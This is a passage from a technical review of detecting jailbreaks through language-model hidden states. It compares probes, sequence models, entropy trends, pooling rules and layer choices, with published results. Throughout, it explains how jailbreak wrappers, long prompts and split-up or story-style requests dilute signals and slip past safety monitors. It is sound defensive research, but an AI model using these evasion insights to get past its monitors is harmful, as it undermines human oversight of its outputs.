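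| Difference between average hidden states | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful and harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Caught and missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have an average visible share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks has a visible share only slightly higher than that.

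A small visible share doesn't make detection impossible, since the probes catch 95% of plain harmful requests with a visible share of 9% to 13%. The formula also leaves out the length of the difference, so a large difference with 3% visible can move the probe's score more than a small one with 10% visible.

Within the part that the probe can use, Doda also found that the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks pointed in much the same direction as the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, with cosines of 0.68 to 0.78. Doda concludes that the probe catches a jailbreak when its final hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request. This is plausible, but the measurement partly guarantees the similarity, because jailbreaks are classed as caught or missed by the probe's own score. The two groups therefore have to differ along whatever raises that score.

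A simpler explanation for why width didn't help is that the probes were trained only on plain prompts. A wider probe can use more directions, but it can't learn from plain prompts which of them would identify a harmful request inside a wrapper.

### Scoring every token

Doda next ran the unchanged probe across the token positions of the prompts it had missed. To compare the score on the harmful request with the score at the end of the prompt, Doda searched the wrapper for the request's exact sequence of tokens. The search succeeded for 87 of the 250 missed jailbreaks on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3.

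In all 279 cases, the probe's score exceeded the threshold somewhere in the request but was below it at the final token. On Llama, the average score fell from 0.998 to 0.174.

These cases make up 40% of the misses and aren't a random sample, because an exact search fails when the wrapper rewrites, encodes or splits up the request. Such wrappers may well hide the harm at every position, and the result doesn't cover them.

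If the probe responds to the request itself, a detector could take the highest score over all tokens. Doda tried this, and it flagged every jailbreak on all three models, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt.

This second result weakens the first. The average scores on Llama show why:

| Prompts | Highest score | Score at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SORRY-Bench requests | 0.999 | 0.929 |
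| Missed jailbreaks with a located request | 0.998 (within the request) | 0.174 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 0.998 | 0.229 |

The harmless prompts also score high on the request and then collapse at the final token, a pattern that Doda describes as the mark of a missed jailbreak. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so its scores in the middle of a sentence may mean little, and a high score somewhere in a 20-token request could occur whether or not the request is harmful. A fairer test would put harmless requests of the same length into the same wrappers and compare the scores on the request tokens.

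*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) provides better evidence that the signal weakens along the prompt, because it measures a contrast between harmful and benign requests. The study compared this contrast under role-play with the contrast for plain requests, scoring a perfect match as 1. For AdvBench requests that the model refused when plain but answered under role-play, the match in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the assistant's turn. When the model still refused under role-play, the match at the start of the assistant's turn was 0.26 to 0.30. The study doesn't claim to have found how the information fails to reach the assistant's turn, and it notes that the two positions also receive different context.

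*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also found that some harm-related activations persisted even when attacks succeeded. *TrajGuard* (2026) found that the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless prompts at the end of the prompt, then moved towards the harmful region as the model replied.

A harmful request's distance from the final token may not be the only reason a probe misses it. In one example from Han and colleagues, their probe missed a request for a hurtful remark about someone's parenting. The request was the last of three tasks, after an explanation of quantum computers and a programming exercise. The harmful words were close to the end, so the two harmless tasks seem to have been enough to cause the miss.

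### A model of the whole sequence

The maximum uses only a prompt's highest-scoring token. Doda's alternative checks whether the whole sequence of hidden states in the user's message is more like those of harmful or harmless training prompts.

Doda first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, its coordinates along the directions in which the training prompts' hidden states vary most. In the running example, the user's message becomes a path of 210 points, one for each token.

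The second step fits a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of sequences, which assumes that each token belongs to one of two modes. (Statisticians call these modes "hidden states", but they are different from the language model's hidden states.) Each mode has an average point and a typical spread along each of the 64 dimensions. Fixed probabilities determine whether the next token stays in the same mode or switches. Fitting adjusts all these numbers to make the training paths as probable as possible, and nobody has to label the modes. Doda fits one such model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, each with only 259 adjustable numbers.

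The third step computes how probable a new path is under each model, adding up all the ways in which its tokens could have moved between the two modes. The score compares the results:

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(path) − log p_harmless(path)]

A positive score means the path is more probable under the harmful model. Dividing by T, the number of tokens, keeps scores from growing simply because a prompt is long. Doda chose the threshold that best separated the plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

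| Model | Jailbreaks flagged | Final-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more jailbreaks than the final-token probe on every language model and flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The final-token probe added little, catching only three jailbreaks on Llama that the sequence model missed.

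The 64 PCA directions also contain more of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The share rises from 3.5% to 11.5% on Llama, and from about 3% to about 30% on the other two models. This somewhat supports looking at directions in which hidden states vary a lot, which Ren and colleagues' image results favoured and Min and colleagues rejected.

It is less clear what the sequence model detects. Suppose that each of the 20 request tokens in the running example adds 3 to the difference between the log probabilities, and the other 190 tokens add nothing. Averaged over all 210 tokens, the score is 60/210, or 0.29, compared with 3 for the request alone. If each of the other tokens looked slightly harmless and subtracted 0.4, the score would be negative, because the total would be 60 − 76 = −16. The model flags 97% of jailbreaks, so it probably doesn't treat the wrapper text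 as clearly harmless, and some of its success may come from the wrapper itself.

The training data could have that effect, because the harmless examples include many ordinary questions from SQuAD, and XSTest prompts are also mostly short questions, whereas jailbreak wrappers tend to be long sets of instructions. Testing harmless requests in these wrappers, such as a role-play about a cake recipe, would show whether the model responds to harm or to this difference in form, but Doda reports no such test.

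Doda checked whether length affected the score. Among jailbreaks, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.29 on Llama, −0.03 on Mistral and 0.25 on OLMo3. Among XSTest prompts, it was between 0.30 and 0.48. Length therefore doesn't explain most of the variation in score within each set, but it may still help to separate long jailbreaks from short harmless questions.

The experiment also doesn't establish that token order matters. Order affects the score only through the probabilities of switching between modes. Doda doesn't report a plain average of per-token scores, which might do nearly as well when computed from the same 64 numbers.

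Doda presents the sequence model as a way to diagnose the final-token probe's failures, not as a detector ready for use. The sequence model still produces false positives, and its modes don't necessarily correspond to anything in the language model. Doda leaves for future work jailbreaks of controlled length, attackers who adapt to the detector, and experiments that test the effect of changing the hidden states along the path.

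### Trends in uncertainty across the prompt

Another way to use token order is to follow a single number along the prompt. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) track the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured at a chosen layer. They train no classifier, but use held-out data to determine whether harmful prompts make this uncertainty trend up or down in each model.

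A language model normally predicts the next token from the last layer. It multiplies the hidden state there by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · h(ℓ, t))

H(ℓ, t) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

H is the entropy of the prediction at layer ℓ and position t. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. The logit lens can distort the predictions of intermediate layers because W is made for the last layer.

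Computing H at every position gives a sequence of entropies for the whole prompt. Two prompts can have the same average entropy but different trends. For example, the sequences (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) both average 3. Nikolenko and colleagues measure the trend in several ways. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. It is −1 for the first sequence and 0.2 for the second. Their monotonicity score is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the two sequences score 1 and 0.5.

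They tested these measures on three models at eight layers each, and focused on a relative depth of about 0.69, the best layer on average. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over six pairings of harmful and harmless datasets:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, depth 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's τ, depth 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average entropy, depth 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
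| Kendall's τ, last layer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Average entropy, last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues argue that average entropy is unreliable because it depends on the model's vocabulary, size and training. Kendall's τ depends only on how the values rank, so their overall level doesn't affect it. That would explain why τ gives similar results on all three models at depth 0.69 while the average doesn't.

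But averages fail only at some layers. On Llama and Qwen3, average entropy at the last layer separates the prompts better than τ does at any layer tested. The paper's case for intermediate layers also depends on the measure. On Llama, τ rises from 0.60 at layer 13 to 0.84 at layer 26, while monotonicity reaches 0.93 by layer 4 and stays close to that until the last layer.

The harmful prompts are plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful questions, without the kind of wrappers that Doda used, although the paper describes its attacks as jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma versions are also base models, which haven't had the training that teaches chat models to refuse. The results therefore don't show whether entropy trends would reveal a request inside a long role-play.

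A further test casts doubt on whether the trends reflect harm. Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless set, which covers sensitive topics in a style close to that of harmful requests, such as a request for a fictional biography of someone who commits identity theft. The AUROC of the monotonicity score fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and to 0.44 on Gemma, which is worse than guessing because the harmless prompts tended to look more harmful than the harmful ones. They conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure rather than its meaning.

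Prompt length could be part of the reason. The model is often uncertain at the start of a prompt, and its entropy may fall as it gets more context. This early fall would span most of a ten-token request but would hardly affect the trend over several hundred tokens. Short prompts would then show a downward trend regardless of content, which is the "harmful" direction on Llama and Qwen3. The researchers list length among the influences on entropy, but they have not compared their scores with a detector that uses length alone.

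## Averages, maxima and learned weights over the prompt

Pooling combines the hidden states or scores of many tokens into one, so a designer doesn't have to pick a single position. But a pooling rule that works on a prompt of 50 tokens can fail on one of 1,000.

### Combining vectors and combining scores

A linear probe gives the token at position t the score s(t) = w · h(t), where w holds the probe's learned weights. Mean pooling averages over all T tokens, either before or after scoring:

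w · [(1/T) Σ h(t)] = (1/T) Σ w · h(t)

The two sides are equal, so a linear probe gives the same result whether the detector averages vectors or scores, but a distance can give different results. Suppose ordinary tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and a prompt has two tokens at +4 and −4. Their average is 0, the same as the mean for ordinary tokens, although each token is four standard deviations out. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses a similar toy case to show how the Mahalanobis distance of an averaged sequence can miss an unusual sequence.

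Maximum pooling also comes in two forms. One keeps the highest token score, and the other builds a vector from the largest value of each coordinate. The second form turns the states (3, 0) and (0, 3) into (3, 3), which neither token had. With the weights (1, −1), the two tokens score 3 and −3, so the first form gives 3 and the second gives 0.

Other rules fall between the mean and the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested softmax pooling, which weights each token by its own score:

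score = Σ a(t) · s(t), with a(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(u)/φ)

The lower sum runs over all tokens u. A very large φ gives nearly the plain mean, and a φ close to zero gives the maximum. Attention pooling instead learns two sets of weights, q to decide how much a token counts and v to decide what it contributes:

score = Σ a(t) · (v · h(t)), with a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(u))

A token that strongly suggests a harmless purpose can therefore get a large weight and lower the score, whereas softmax pooling would give it almost no weight.

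A sliding window averages the scores of a few neighbouring tokens at a time, and the detector keeps the highest average. An exponential moving average works similarly but needs less memory, because it updates a single number at each token, m(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · m(t − 1), where s(t) is the token's score. The detector again keeps the highest value.

The rules can rank the same two prompts differently:

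| Rule | Token scores 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0 | Token scores 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| Softmax, φ = 1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Highest two-token average | 4 | 2.5 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The maximum and softmax rules favour a single spike, while the mean and the two kinds of local average favour a sustained signal, which a 20-token harmful request would ideally produce.

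### How a long prompt hides a short request

Suppose a harmful request raises a probe's score by one unit on each of its 20 tokens and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The mean then rises by 20/T. Suppose also that each token's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, independently of the others. The mean then varies by 1/√T, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

(20/T) / (1/√T) = 20/√T

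| Tokens in the message | Shift in the mean | Noise in the mean | Ratio | AUROC, if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 210 (the running example) | 0.095 | 0.069 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The AUROC column assumes that the harmless prompts have the same length as the attacks.

In real prompts, the noise in token scores is correlated, because the tokens share a topic, language and style, and attention copies information between them. If every pair of token scores has a correlation of ρ, the noise in the mean is √(1/T + (1 − 1/T) · ρ), which never falls below √ρ however long the prompt is. With ρ = 0.1, the ratio is 1.2 at 50 tokens and 0.06 at 1,000. Attention can also help the detector by carrying signs of the request to later tokens, so that more than 20 tokens shift. Only measurements can show which effect is larger.

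Averaging over a short window avoids the dilution. A 16-token window that lies entirely within the request keeps the full shift of one unit, while independent noise falls to 1/√16, or 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4 at any prompt length. But a longer prompt has more windows, which makes a false alarm more likely.

### False alarms from a maximum

Suppose a harmless token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the detector takes the maximum over T independent tokens, the chance of flagging a harmless prompt is

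1 − 0.999^T

This is about 19% for 210 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Keeping the rate at 1% for a 1,000-token prompt would require a per-token rate of about 0.001%.

Correlation between token scores lowers the false-positive rate. If scores came in blocks of ten identical values, 1,000 tokens would give 100 independent chances of a false positive, and the rate would be 9.5%. The number of chances still grows with length, so a threshold set on short prompts will be too low for long ones.

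### Comparisons on harmful prompts and other texts

For harmful prompts, the available comparisons favour the last token over the mean. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) projected hidden states onto a harmfulness direction in three models. It reports F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Model | First token | Mean | Last token |
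|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 80.6 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.3 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.3 |

The first token's score is surprisingly high, given that its activations can't contain information about later tokens. But F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. If two thirds were harmful, flagging every prompt would score 80. The gaps between the columns are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

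Dilution also affects the last token. When the researchers appended harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. A variant the paper calls max-pooling held up better, at 83.8, but it takes the maximum over layers rather than tokens.

*SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector built with labelled jailbreaks and compares using the last token with using the mean over all tokens on two models. On text, the last token gave the higher F1 on both models. Mean pooling missed fewer attacks but flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts. A badly placed threshold can cause this pattern, so these error rates don't establish that the mean ranks prompts poorly.

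Most comparisons of pooling rules concern properties other than jailbreaks. The broadest, *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), tests 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts such as academic tone, narrative and politeness. Toxicity is the concept closest to harmfulness. The texts are passages from public datasets, not requests to a chat model or its replies. Agarwal used three base models and read one layer of each, choosing the layer by how well mean pooling worked there.

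Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for truthfulness in answers to questions and for positive sentiment in reviews. They used three instruction-tuned models without a chat template. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) in replies, and for high stakes in user prompts and whole conversations. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's output could have serious consequences, such as when a user asks for medical advice, whether or not anyone intends harm. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules for compliance detectors in 20 domains, on texts that include a reply.

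The AUROCs below are averages over each study's models or domains:

| Study | Property | Text | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | 17 text concepts | passages | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | truthfulness | answers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | sentiment | reviews | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression | high stakes | conversations | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
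| Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression | deception | replies | 0.57 | 0.72 | not tested |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | compliance | texts with replies | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Agarwal's best rule reached 0.7799, against 0.7640 for the last token. The average gap is small partly because most rules scored nearly perfectly on six concepts and all rules scored near chance on five others. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, which include toxicity, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11.

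That rule cuts a passage into four equal chunks, averages each one, and then averages the four results. If the chunks are exactly equal, this gives the plain mean, which scored 0.7700. In passages of 300 to 500 tokens, any tokens left over from the division barely change the weights, so the two rules should differ noticeably only on the shorter texts that Agarwal used for toxicity and deference. The result is therefore weak evidence for chunking. A token picked at random scored 0.7649, slightly above the last token, which suggests that the end of these passages didn't summarize the rest.

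Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token outperformed the maximum by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and property. The mean was slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, but the sentiment differences weren't statistically significant.

McKenzie and colleagues studied high-stakes interactions in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic user prompts and tested them on real and synthetic conversations, including medical ones. Probes using attention, softmax or mean pooling did best, and those using the last token did consistently poorly.

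In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) built monitors that can move from one model to another. They describe each hidden state by its angles to the states of a fixed set of examples, since those angles are comparable across models. For trivia questions they read the final prompt token, and for safety they averaged over the tokens of the reply. They computed the angles for each token before averaging, an order that matters because angles aren't linear in the hidden state.

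The study's labels marked a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, a dataset of potentially harmful questions, an ordinary probe on the averaged reply reached an AUROC of 0.965. The portable version reached 0.949 on the model it was trained on, and 0.864 on a different model after a calibration step that chose which model's probe to transfer. Averages over a reply can work well, but the study doesn't compare them with the reply's last token.

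### Why the results disagree

The best rule for combining tokens depends partly on where the evidence lies in the text. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole situation, which favours rules that use every token. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final answer. A last-token probe did best there, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new data, and both averaged probes came last. An attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the token that repeated the user's false answer.

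*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found a similar split in environmental, social and governance text. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and the coordinate-wise maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks. The paper suggests this is because the latter two are harder and depend on a few strong signals. A harmful request in a long role-play is also a local signal, which should favour a maximum or a window over a mean.

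A maximum can also fail because of the probe's training. Sadeghi and Becker computed their direction from last-token states and applied it to every token. States in the middle of a text have different averages and spreads from those at the end, so their scores may not be comparable. They note that they never fitted a direction on all positions, so their result doesn't rule out that a maximum would work with such a direction. Doda's maximum, which flagged every harmless XSTest prompt, had the same mismatch between training and use.

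Training the token features together with the maximum can reverse the result. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in replies, the maximum beat the mean for all 12 pairs of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points out of 100. Both versions had the same architecture and tuning budget, so the pooling rule was the main difference between them.

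How well averaging works depends on which tokens are included. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, averaging over all tokens lowered AUROC by 0.099 compared with using the last token, but averaging over the reply alone lowered it by only 0.020. Bajwa and Poesio left template tokens out of the average because they were identical in both classes and diluted it. Template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples. A jailbreak detector can't exclude the text wrapped around a request in the same way unless the request has already been located in the prompt.

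"Last token" also means different tokens in different studies. In a chat prompt, it may be a template token where information about the request has collected. Bajwa and Poesio instead read the last token of the text itself, and Agarwal's passages have no template. A poor result at the end of an ordinary passage is therefore weak evidence about the final prompt token of a chat model.

The way a study computes its direction can matter more than the pooling rule. In Agarwal's tests, the choice of method changed the average AUROC by about 0.15, nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests, the last token scored 0.571 with logistic regression and 0.696 with the difference between class means.

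### Detectors for deployed models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's probes combine information from different tokens. The probes detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they read both the prompt and the reply as the model writes it. Each training exchange has a single label, but much of a harmful exchange may be harmless text. Training the probe to predict that label at every token would teach it to treat harmless openings as suspicious.

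They made two changes to avoid this. First, they averaged scores over a 16-token window, so that one stray token couldn't condemn an exchange. Then they weighted the training loss at each position by the averaged score z(t):

loss = Σ w(t) · loss(t), with w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

With τ = 1 and averaged scores of −3, −3 and 4, the weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. In a harmful exchange, training therefore barely penalises low scores on the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, it mainly penalises the highest score, which is most likely to cause a false alarm. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

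In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number. Triggering on a high value at any point is close to taking a maximum over the exchange, so false alarms could be frequent. Anthropic handles them by having the probe trigger a separate classifier. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to this classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of pooling.

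Some attacks split up a request so that no single window of text contains all of it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a codebase in which several functions each return one fragment of a harmful question, and the model has to put the question together. Attention could still combine the fragments in later hidden states, but they found that such attacks often became detectable only after the reply began.

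In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied only prompts. Their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set every threshold on short prompts, then tested on long ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

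| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 70.5% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 2.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Trained with attention, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
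| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows nearly isolate the effect of the pooling rule, because the moving-average detector starts from a linear probe trained with mean pooling. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut missed jailbreaks from 70.5% to 3.0%. These jailbreaks applied existing techniques to short attack prompts, so the mean can fail on prompts far shorter than 900,000 tokens. However, the moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean.

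Attention pooling worked on jailbreaks but not on very long prompts. Its weights must add up to one, so a million unimportant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. If each of 20 request tokens gets about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they receive 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 6% in a 900,000-token prompt. The paper describes attention pooling as flagging too much on long inputs, but in its own results the method missed most attacks and flagged no harmless prompts.

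Taking a maximum removed the dilution but produced the false alarms expected from the earlier arithmetic. One version with 20 separately learned maxima flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The window rule in the last row limits both problems, since it weights each token only relative to its neighbours and several of them must contribute to a high score. Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments, although other top designs performed about equally well.

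Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. On other datasets, where training and test texts came from the same distribution, attention probes slightly outperformed taking the maximum. The advantage of windows therefore seems to come mainly from the difference in length between training and test prompts. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks rewritten as natural-sounding stories.

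Kramár and colleagues didn't include a last-token probe, so their results don't show whether a window beats the final prompt token on long attacks. Their long prompts also change both the length of the prompt and the share of it that is harmful. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these two effects in tests of safety classifiers. One set of prompts dilutes a short harmful text by surrounding it with neutral text, while another reaches the same length without dilution by repeating the harmful text.

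### Pooling for anomaly scores

The arithmetic of dilution and false alarms also applies to anomaly scores, because it doesn't depend on where the token scores come from. Mean pooling also makes even a harmless prompt's distance from the ordinary average depend on its length, because an average over more tokens varies less.

Suppose a detector uses 32 uncorrelated directions, tokens are independent, and every calibration prompt has 200 tokens. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new harmless 200-token prompt averages 32. The average rises to 128 for a harmless 50-token prompt, because its pooled state has four times the variance, and falls to 6.4 for a harmless 1,000-token prompt. If the 1,000-token prompt contained a 20-token request that shifted each of its tokens by one standard deviation along one direction, the average would rise by less than 0.1. The detector would therefore flag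 short harmless questions and miss jailbreaks in long prompts. Correlation between real tokens would weaken the effect, but a designer should still calibrate on prompts of similar length to those being tested.

Direct evidence on unsupervised scores is limited. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) computed Mahalanobis distances using the mean over tokens, the coordinate-wise maximum or the last token. It tested a Gemma model and a guard model, a version fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The last token of the guard model did best overall. On jailbreaks it scored 64.7%, compared with 50.0% for the last token of the original model.

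The paper gives two reasons for this result. The last token has access to the whole text, and guard models are trained to classify from that token. The second reason doesn't apply to an ordinary chat model, so the result may overstate how well the last token would work in one. The guard model was also trained on labelled unsafe text, even though the distance computed from its states uses no labels.

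The advantages of softmax pooling, attention-weighted windows and maxima over learned features come from probes trained on labelled examples. An anomaly detector has no labels from which to learn which tokens matter. *AP-OOD* partly makes up for this with a form of attention pooling that can be trained on ordinary sequences alone. But nothing in that training specifically leads it to give a harmful request more weight than a rare name or an unusual piece of code.

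## What layer-by-layer comparisons have found

A detector must take hidden states from some layer, whichever tokens it reads or averages. Papers often recommend the middle layers, but differ on which layers count as the middle.

In this section, early, middle and late layers are those in the first, second and final thirds of a model's depth. In a 32-layer model, the middle runs from layer 11 to layer 21. Mia and colleagues draw the same boundaries in their text, but their list of settings extends the middle group to 70% of the depth, so layer 22 is late according to the text and middle according to the list. Liu, He and colleagues place "mid-depth" at roughly 50–70% in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, which shifts the relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer model. The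 depths below use each paper's own layer numbers.

### Distances from helpful prompts

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an early comparison of layers using an anomaly score. The data were two sets of conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. People asked for ordinary assistance in the helpfulness set and tried to provoke harmful replies in the harmlessness set. The researchers took one vector of activations per prompt, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the helpfulness prompts alone, and tested whether the harmlessness prompts scored higher.

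The helpfulness prompts formed a single class, so ordinary relative Mahalanobis distance would have needed a separate background set. Bai and colleagues instead subtracted a diagonal distance computed from the same prompts:

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (z − μ)

D keeps the variances in C and sets all other entries to zero. In the earlier two-coordinate case, P follows the correlation among ordinary prompts and scores 4.4 − 8 = −3.6. Q goes against it and scores 40 − 8 = 32. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that comes from each coordinate on its own.

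In the large models, the middle layers gave the highest AUROC, with the best result, about 0.85, in a 64-layer model with 52 billion parameters. The error bars are standard deviations over three random splits of the data, so they give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

The advantage of middle layers may depend on model size. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues used the last layer for their two smallest models, which have four and six layers, and a middle layer for all the others. A four-layer model has few middle layers, so this choice is weak evidence about larger models.

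The second experiment also gave the detector a few labelled harmful prompts. With ten of them, AUROC rose to 0.94 (±0.02) in the 64-layer model and reached 0.86 (±0.01) in the four-layer model. The four-layer result was about the same as the best result without labels from a model 4,000 times larger.

People wrote the harmlessness prompts while probing the models of 2022, before most of today's jailbreak wrappers existed. Like any anomaly score, this one could also rise when only the topic changes.

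### Probes that work at most depths

Later comparisons mostly train a separate probe for each layer. Liu and colleagues did this for seven open Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a small neural network with 100 hidden units that read the last token. The data consisted of 1,000 harmful prompts from a collection of captions for explicit images and 1,000 generated descriptions of pleasant home scenes, with a fifth kept for testing.

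For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probe could barely separate the two sets using the initial token vectors, but it separated them well after one layer. Its performance then generally improved with depth, reaching nearly perfect AUROC in the deeper layers. The poor result before the first layer is expected because attention has not yet moved information between tokens.

Liu and colleagues highlight the layers between 50% and 70% of the depth, where AUROC was often above 0.9 across the model families. In their Qwen3-4B results, however, the deeper layers did at least as well.

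Probes can do well at early layers on this training data because explicit captions and home scenes use different vocabulary, and one attention step may carry enough of that information to the last token. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports a more extreme case, in which harmfulness probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even on a model close to its random initialization. The post attributes this to a few distinctive words that were enough to identify the harmful examples. A test that probes can pass using vocabulary alone can't rank layers by how well they represent harm.

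Mia and colleagues used a harder contrast for plain requests. They trained on 52,000 benign prompts, 32,490 plain malicious prompts and about 9,800 jailbreaks of nine kinds. As before, the probe was a support vector machine reading the last token. The table gives the detection accuracy, in percent, for plain HarmBench requests and for "Jailbroken", an attack family named after a 2023 study of why safety training fails:

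| Layer (relative depth) | Plain, Llama-2-7B | Plain, Vicuna-7B | Plain, Mistral-7B | Jailbroken, Llama-2-7B | Jailbroken, Vicuna-7B | Jailbroken, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0.00) | 53.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| 4 (0.13) | 75.5 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 93.2 |
| 8 (0.25) | 89.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| 13 (0.41) | 96.5 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
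| 16 (0.50) | 99.5 | 91.0 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 94.7 | 97.9 |
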